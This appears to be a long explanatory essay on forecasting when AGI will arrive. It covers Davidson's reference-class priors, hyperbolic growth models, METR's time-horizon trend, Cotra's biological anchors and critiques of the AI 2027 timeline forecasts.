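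A second reference class, used to check the method, consists of technologies that researchers in 2020 hoped would change the world, including AGI. If the same reasoning gave each of ten such projects a high chance of success, it would predict several world-changing technologies every decade, far more than history has produced. Davidson expected ten projects to produce fewer than one such technology every two decades, and derived an upper limit of 1/100. Halving that expectation gave him a stricter limit of 1/300. He thought the principle was sound but put very little weight on these numbers.

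Davidson also considered technological developments that transformed work and society. He assumed that there had been two in history and that the chance of another in any year depends on that year's technical progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, so this gave an upper limit of 1/130. He found the class somewhat informative, but it has only two cases, and he allowed that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

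The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, meaning statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long such conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Davidson had better data for this class than for any other, but he trusted the class least because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

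| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 at that value | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2% and 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
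| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson used no formula to combine the classes. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess was 1/300 or perhaps a little higher. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

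Given these reference classes, a first-trial probability of 1/2 or of one in a million would be hard to defend. Choosing a value between 1/1000 and 1/100 is mostly judgement, but the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 1.5% to 8.9% across that range. The method also has no track record. Davidson wanted to test it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have been calibrated, but he left that for future work.

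Davidson argues that this permissive method would not give respectable odds to everything people have sought for a long time, such as a way to turn lead into gold, because the inputs would differ. Alchemists started centuries before AI researchers, no serious field pursues their goal today, and experts never agreed that it was feasible. Most experts agree that AGI is possible in principle, and the human brain is an example of a generally intelligent system.

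### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort because thousands of people worked on AI in 2019 and only a handful did in 1957. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because later work usually adds less than earlier work. An extra researcher-year meant much more when the total was a hundred than when it was a hundred thousand. He also had no idea whether AGI would take ten times the effort so far or ten thousand times, and percentage steps spread the probability over that whole range.

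He then chose the first-trial probability for this new unit so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He took the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of the research workforce in the United States since 1930. AI had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At these rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year in a typical field.

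The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With N = 300, the formula gives a probability of about 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8.0%, close to the 7.9% Davidson reports. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but with N this large, the extra chances have the larger effect.

The other definition counts a trial as each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation ("compute") used to train a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and Davidson expected a further hundredfold fall by 2036. He tried two guesses for how much developers would spend on their largest training run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. The lower guess was soon out of date, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

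Davidson also had to assume how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of all past research. If the number is about five, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher. Other versions, based on estimates of the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution, gave between 9% and 29%. His central estimate for compute was 15%.

The same first-trial probability for a calendar year led to estimates of 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on what counted as a trial. Davidson weighted the three definitions equally, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build it so far. His final estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%.

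Davidson's low estimate was 1%, which assumed a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and did not use compute trials. His high estimate was 18%, which assumed a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth in research and spending, and probably a starting date of 2000. He considered both estimates quite extreme because each combines several choices that push in the same direction.

### Six more years without AGI

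Davidson's count stopped at the end of 2020. By his definition AGI still hadn't arrived six years later, so the number of failed years has grown from 64 to 70. For N = 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is now

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

This figure isn't in Davidson's report, but it follows from his formula. He published a similar update for his full mixture of models, in which his 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

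The denominator, 379, is the same as it was in 2020, because it counts the imaginary failures plus every year from 1957 to 2036. The numerator has fallen from 16 to 10, because each year that passes without AGI removes one chance. The estimate for any single coming year has fallen only slightly, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

In those six years, AI went from GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs, to systems that can complete hours of skilled work alone. The formula would have given the same 2.6% if research had made no progress since 2020, because the only information it uses about each year is whether AGI arrived.

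Davidson deliberately left out evidence about progress in AI. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not been built. The result is a prior, which the forecaster should then update on all other evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this other evidence would mostly lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, since the systems of the time were so far from it. By late 2026, it more plausibly raises the near-term chance.

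The probability a forecaster reaches after seeing that evidence still depends on the prior. A credence of 10/379 means odds of 10 to 369 against AGI by 2036. To reach an even chance, a forecaster would need evidence about 37 times as likely in a world on course for AGI by 2036 as in one that isn't. Suppose an AI system passes five independent tests, each of which doubles the odds, as the test of office work did in the earlier example. A forecaster who started at 2.6% would reach about 46%, while one who started from Gott's rule, now 10/80 or 12.5%, would reach about 82%. Someone who thinks progress since 2020 makes AGI likely within a decade can therefore accept Davidson's prior only by claiming that the progress is very strong evidence.

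### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

Many readers of the report objected to its basic assumption that inventors have the same chance of success each year. One critic argued that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, because they lacked the materials and any theory of electricity. Once nineteenth-century inventors had both, success became nearly inevitable. On this view, the first trial had no chance of success, and its probability can't be used to estimate that of the seventieth.

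Another reader replied that Thomas Edison's team had searched for a filament by testing thousands of materials, which does resemble repeated trials with fixed odds. But that search came at the end, after decades of work by others. Such a model may describe the last few years of an invention, but Davidson's count covers the whole history.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false and gives three replies. The simplest is to start counting trials later. If there was no chance of building AGI in the first ten years, the first trial can be 1966. He admits this is only a partial answer, since the real chance wouldn't have jumped from zero in a single year.

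He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines, which is closer to the history of the light bulb. To compare them with the original model, he kept the chance of AGI within the first century fixed at about 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because more of that 25% fell in the later decades.

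That result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knows that several remain and that they are independent, the estimate can fall sharply. When Davidson used Laplace's starting value of 1/2 for each achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. But nobody can say how many are left without examining the technology.

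Davidson's last reply is that the model doesn't need trials. The formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, and a forecaster can choose that distribution directly. Setting N = 300 means assigning a 50% chance of success within 299 years of effort and a 25% chance within 100. Someone who finds "the probability of success in 1957" meaningless can instead ask how likely a field like AI is to succeed in its first century, and calculate N from the answer. Davidson argues that any other reasonable distribution with the same starting assumptions would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he calls the argument inconclusive.

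This answers the complaint about first trials fairly well, but not the critic's other point, that inventions become likely quite suddenly once the groundwork is complete. If the groundwork for AGI is nearly complete, AGI is unusually likely in the 2030s, but a probability distribution that assumes complete ignorance can't reflect that. The forecaster can find out whether the groundwork is nearly complete only by looking at the work itself.

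### Mathematical conjectures after 2026

The annual rate of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures came from cases that human mathematicians had worked on. At that rate, about 62% of conjectures would still be open after 80 years, so one that had been open since the 1940s was not unusual.

In 2026, Nature reported that an OpenAI system had solved a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had set 80 years earlier, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. GPT also solved a problem he set in 1966, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Nature, people who had tried the 1966 problem before had started by restating it in terms of probability, while GPT solved it in its original terms.

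A new kind of solver was now settling problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It can work on many problems at once and doesn't need years of training for each specialism. A forecaster who still used an annual rate of 1 in 170 would give an open conjecture a 6% chance of being settled within ten years. If the true rate has risen tenfold, to 1 in 17, the chance is 45%. Collecting more data on twentieth-century conjectures wouldn't correct the mistake.

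We can't measure the new rate from a few famous successes unless we also know how many problems the systems tried, so the best approach would be to fix a list of open conjectures in advance and count how many are settled each year. With 100 conjectures on the list, at the old rate we would expect about six solutions in a decade. Six in one year would be very hard to attribute to luck. The count should also leave out problems that someone had already solved, even if finding the old solution was useful. For example, Scientific American describes how Google's Gemini found a remark deep in a 1981 paper whose author had settled an Erdős problem without knowing it.

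A higher rate for conjectures also doesn't mean that all of mathematics has sped up equally. Part of mathematicians' work is deciding which questions are worth asking, and AI Impacts' figure doesn't measure that. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post that it is a misconception that mathematicians simply pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them.

Davidson gave this class the least weight, so correcting it would barely change his 8%. But the class he trusted most could have the same problem, because its median of 75 years comes from fields in which people did all the research. If AI systems now do part of AI research, a calendar year contains more research effort than it used to and, by Davidson's own method of counting researchers, should count as more than one trial. With N = 300, counting each of the ten years to the end of 2036 as two trials raises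 the chance of AGI from 2.6% to 20/389, or 5.1%.

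## What happens when a past trend is extended to the event?

Davidson's formula leaves out how far AI has progressed. A forecaster who wants to use that evidence can choose something measurable, plot it over time, and extend the line until it reaches the level that the event seems to require. The forecaster has to choose both the shape of the line and the required level, and past data may not determine either.

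### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. A town of 1,000 people that doubles every 40 years has 2,000 after 40 years, 4,000 after 80 and about 33 million after 600. Its population can eventually pass any number, but it never becomes infinite, because each doubling takes another 40 years.

Hyperbolic growth is faster. Suppose the town's first doubling takes 40 years, the second 20, the third 10, and so on. The total time stays under 80 years however many doublings we count, so the formula gives an infinite population after 80 years.

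This pattern appears when the growth rate is proportional to the size already reached. In the equation from Ord's paper, that is the case n = 2:

dN/dt = k × N²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, t\*, and N is infinite when 1/N is zero. The solution is

N = 1 / (k × (t\* − t))

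so N doubles whenever the time left before t\* halves.

The curve reaches infinity in finite time if each doubling takes any fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes d, all of them together take d/(1 − q). Even if each doubling is only 1% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 100 times the first doubling time.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to about two dozen estimates of world population. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recount, the estimates covered two millennia and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. (It would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.) The formula was

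N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The table compares it with modern estimates of the population.

| Year | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

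The formula was fitted to data ending in 1958, and it predicted population well for the next three decades. In 1990 the world had about 5% more people than it predicted. Population dropped below the curve during the 1990s, and when the date came there were a little over eight billion people.

The fit captured a real historical pattern in which larger populations grew faster. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. Kremer explained this as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people.

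Kremer also looked for evidence outside the world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If the loop is real, the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster, and their technology and population density in 1500 followed that order. The regions are few and differed in much besides population, but this is better support for the hyperbola than a good fit alone.

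The loop broke when technological progress stopped speeding up population growth. As incomes rose and fewer children died, parents chose to have smaller families. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now. Nobody could have predicted this change from two thousand years of population totals.

Someone watching the growth rate could have noticed the break about twenty years before the totals fell below the curve. The formula implied that growth would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, and was down to about 1.8% by 1990.

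Ord argues that a hyperbola can be a good model for part of a process even if something stops the process before it reaches infinity. A hyperbola describes world population before the 1960s fairly well, for example. But a forecaster who extends a hyperbola to a dramatic event usually cares about the last stretch of the curve, where it is least reliable.

### One accelerating economy, or three steady ones?

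Economic output could keep accelerating after population growth slows, since people who have fewer children may still each produce more. In the 2008 debate, Hanson classed AI with farming and industry, a comparison based on numbers he had published in 2000. He had fitted a combination of exponential growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years.

In Hanson's fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The industrial rate is faster than the world economy has ever sustained, because the fit treats the modern economy as a mixture of farming and industry. The first change of mode made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 140 times faster. If a third change is of similar size, output will double every 9 to 16 days.

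Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin from how much world output grew during each earlier mode. Output had grown by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode took over. If industry follows the same pattern, its successor should appear within about a century of 2000. He said the data only weakly suggested this. The pattern comes from two changes of mode, and a third might not resemble them.

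In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks continually push output up or down. Because of these shocks, the model gives a distribution of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out. Li and colleagues found that the random timing of improvements also spreads out the date in a model of AI research. In their model the uncertainty about the date doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining, however close the date comes.

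Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and checking how unlikely the next figure was under that fit. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and slower in recent decades. Random shocks can account for some of this, but the model assumes that each shock is independent of the last. The recent slowdown has lasted about half a century, and falling birth rates are a likely cause. A model that treats the slowdown as a series of independent shocks will predict a recovery too soon, so the estimate of 2047 is probably too early even if the rest of the model is right.

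Both forecasts rely on rough ancient data. Published estimates of world population in AD 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Nobody measured output at the time either. The economist Bradford DeLong, who produced one of the standard series, estimated ancient incomes largely from population growth. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that figures this rough can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

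Hanson and Roodman interpret much the same history differently. Roodman treats acceleration as the normal state of the economy and the last fifty years as the exception, whereas Hanson sees steady growth as normal and the next jump as something that could come without any prior acceleration. Neither forecast mentions AGI, so using either to predict when AGI will arrive also requires assuming that AGI would cause the explosion in output.

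### Measuring AI in human working time

The trend that AI forecasters now discuss most covers only a few years, but it is based on direct measurements of AI. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in a paper by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). The paper measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

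To measure it, METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. (The average is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person.) An AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

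odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1. If β is 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself usually works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

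Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old tasks. Much of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the tasks. The change lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

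By November 2026 METR needed harder tasks again. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

The long end of the scale is the least certain. The 228-task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon of a system near the top of the range. When METR changed the data so that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

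These errors affect forecast dates less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling moves a forecast by about four months.

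Each doubling of a time horizon may not be an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI systems and compared that with how long the tasks took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to a straight line, but checking whether it stays straight at hundreds of hours would require tasks of that length.

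### From 27 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will count as transformative when its horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed from 27 hours is

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months each, that takes about 22 months. At the older pace of 196 days it takes 40 months.

The forecaster may also think that progress is accelerating. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, 6.2 doublings take

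3.6 × (1 − 0.9^6.2) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 17 months

and the horizon reaches infinity within 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, or by November 2029. It is the population curve again, with a gentler bend.

A working year and a working month of 167 hours are both natural thresholds, but the month is only 2.6 doublings away. The count in the table starts on 20 November 2026, when METR published its report.

| Pace of doubling | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
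|---|---|---|
| 196 days each | 16.9 months (April 2028) | 40.0 months (March 2030) |
| 3.6 months each | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 22.4 months (October 2028) |
| 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 8.7 months (August 2027) | 17.3 months (April 2028) |

Changing the threshold moves the date by 9 to 23 months, depending on the pace, and changing the pace moves it by 8 to 23 months, depending on the threshold. The two choices therefore matter about equally, but more measurements of AI systems can help only with the choice of pace. Someone who expects a slow pace and a low threshold gives the same month, April 2028, as someone who expects an accelerating pace and a high threshold.

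The data also leave some doubt about which curve to extend. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which could mean continuous acceleration, as in Roodman's model, or a single change to a faster steady pace, as in Hanson's. An S-shaped curve is also possible, and it might flatten out before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. METR doesn't fit one because it sees no slowdown yet, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

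Neither threshold meets Davidson's definition of AGI. METR's tasks come mainly from computing, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. METR compares the times humans took to those of a new hire with little background knowledge, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. An AI that could do a year of such work unaided might still fail at a week-long task with no exact definition of success.

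Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The longer horizons were converted from scores on a broader index of benchmarks, not measured by METR, and critics replied that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. If the gap is close to a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would add about 18 months at the fastest steady pace in the table. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, and slower growth would make the delay longer.

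### When is it reasonable to extend a trend?

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know the law that governs how the planets move, and nothing is likely to disturb the planets in the meantime. Forecasters rarely know as much about a trend in technology, but how reliably they can extend it also depends on whether they understand what drives it and whether anything is likely to disrupt it.

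The mechanism behind the growth in time horizons is only partly known. Developers train larger systems on more computation with better methods, and the systems improve, but there is no established law for how much computation it takes to double the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, but they point out that release dates play no part in calculating it, so the exponential growth is purely something that METR observed. The observed trend gives no indication of what would end it, just as the population totals gave none.

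The inputs are also changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train systems by rewarding correct results (reinforcement learning). Once this training uses much of developers' computation, its share can't keep rising, and some of the extra speed may disappear. Work that needs judgement may not have sped up as much. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

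Other changes could speed the trend up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model uses time horizons as one of its inputs, brought their forecasts forward (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If AI is now doing part of the research, a doubling time measured over the years when people did nearly all of it may be too long.

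A trend is also somewhat more credible if it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. METR has tested its success curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, but this only shows how well a curve predicts the same AI system's performance on other tasks. To test whether the trend predicts next year's systems, someone has to record a forecast and compare it with those systems' results.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the past trend in AI time horizons to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her median to 24 hours in case the pace had quickened, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she already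 thought her forecast was much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval on that measurement ran from about 5 hours to 66.

In November, METR reported 27 hours, very close to her original median. The new tasks make this an imperfect test, but the extended trend was more accurate than the revision she was inclined to make after a single noisy result. Taken at face value, the rise from five hours to 27 in about a year means one doubling every five months, between the two steady paces in the table.

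This is good evidence for extending the trend by another year, but much weaker evidence for extending it to a working year, or 2,000 hours. Cotra's forecast covered a little over two doublings, and reaching 2,000 hours would take more than six. The population formula also stayed accurate for three decades beyond its data, while population grew by about 80%. It failed before population had doubled again, because families changed in a way the formula left out.

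## Can a model of how AGI would be built do better?

Unlike an extended trend, a causal model represents the process behind the trend, so a forecaster can use it to work out what would happen if the causes changed. The forecaster splits the event into quantities that people can estimate separately, then calculates what the estimates together imply about the event.

The calculation may be no harder than working out when a couple can afford a house. They need to know the price, how much they have saved and how fast their savings grow. If the price jumps, they can change that number and keep the others.

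### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for AI in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The report estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact rather than ability, but AGI in Davidson's sense would probably meet it.

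Cotra assumed that developers would train one very large neural network and that computation was their main constraint. The computation required is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes.

Nobody knew this number, so Cotra estimated it from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. But there are several ways to count the computation that went into the brain. Her estimate based on what one brain does from birth to age 32 had a median of 10²⁸ operations. Her estimate based on what every nervous system has done since the first neurons evolved was 10⁴¹, 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

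Three anchors in between start from the brain's speed. Cotra multiplied the speed of a brain-like network by the amount of experience it would need in training:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per second of experience, which she put at about 10¹⁶. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. (This is a different quantity from METR's time horizon.) D is the number of such stretches of experience, which she estimated from the way existing networks need more data as they grow. In her medium-horizon anchor, H is around 30,000 seconds, or eight hours, and her median implies a D of about 10¹⁴:

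10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude.

The table lists her anchors with the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report. The genome anchor assumes a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

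| Anchor | Median operations | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

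Each anchor is a spread of values around its median, and the weights mix them into a single distribution. Cotra chose the weights by judgement and described them as "dependent on intuitive priors", but she used one piece of evidence to trim the low end. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, with about 10²³ operations for roughly a million dollars. If a little more computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have bought it already. Cotra therefore removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

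That leaves the savings. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

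2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5

At that speed, an order of magnitude takes a little over two and a half years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ operations, which left the medium-horizon anchor 11.5 orders of magnitude away. Closing that gap would take 29 years, which gives 2049. The lifetime anchor gives 2033 and the evolution anchor gives 2066.

Cotra's own calculation was more detailed, with a faster start and limits on spending and chips. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

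### Do the anchors bear on how AGI is built?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation the brain uses doesn't show how much an engineer would need to build AGI. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. An artificial mind would use computation differently from a brain, just as it would use electricity differently. He also expected a new method to make the calculation obsolete. The record of such forecasts gives him some support, since the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing power in 1988 to predict human-level machines by 2010.

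Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of the criticism concerned assumptions about AI development that Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he argued that the method is useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Training a giant network is the brute-force approach, and transformative AI would come sooner if someone found a cleverer one, so the model gives a rough latest date.

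Reading the result as a latest date is sensible, but a latest date should be later than the forecaster's median, and many readers took 2050 as the median. The limit also holds only if brute force works at some affordable scale.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario described below, thought her original date was about twenty years too late. He traced the error to her forecast of algorithmic progress in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and they had become about three times as efficient a year. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of programs that classify images, and had adjusted it towards slower progress. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other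 main part of the model.

With better algorithms, longer training runs and more spending, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. At that rate, the 11.5 orders of magnitude take 11 years instead of 29, which moves the simplified forecast from 2049 to 2031. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves it to 2035. John Crox did the full calculation in 2025 with Davidson's extension of the model, which allows for AI speeding up research, and got 2030.

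The anchors mattered less than the argument about them suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel. However, the later data correct only the estimate of how fast the compute needed for AGI falls. Nobody can check how much is needed until someone builds AGI, so Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors remains open. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025 without producing AGI, which is a reason to lower that anchor's 5% weight further.

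Yudkowsky also argued for an earlier date, since researchers would probably invent better methods before the 2050s if existing ones weren't going to succeed until then. No such replacement has appeared, but existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. A model that considers only one way to build AGI will tend to give dates that are too late if there are other ways to build it.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

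By 2025 forecasters could measure how AI systems performed on long tasks, so they no longer had to base their forecasts on the brain. That April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, along with several supporting forecasts.

The timelines forecast concerned a narrower milestone than AGI: a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the forecasters started from AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 15 minutes, and extended it to the length a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland put that length at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

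Each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doublings every 4.5 months and about the same to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. On the steady curve, reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes 45 months and reaching Lifland's takes 73, if a working year has 2,000 hours. On the accelerating curve, they take 29 and 37 months. Making the target 80 times longer adds 28 months on the steady curve but only eight on the accelerating one. The forecasters then shortened all these times to allow for AI's help with research.

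In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal examined the models' code and found that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The forecast therefore depends very little on the measurements of AI.

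titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. The formula for AI's help with research had a different problem. Run backwards, it implied that research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed, although Jurkovic thought AI had sped research up by only 3% to 30%.

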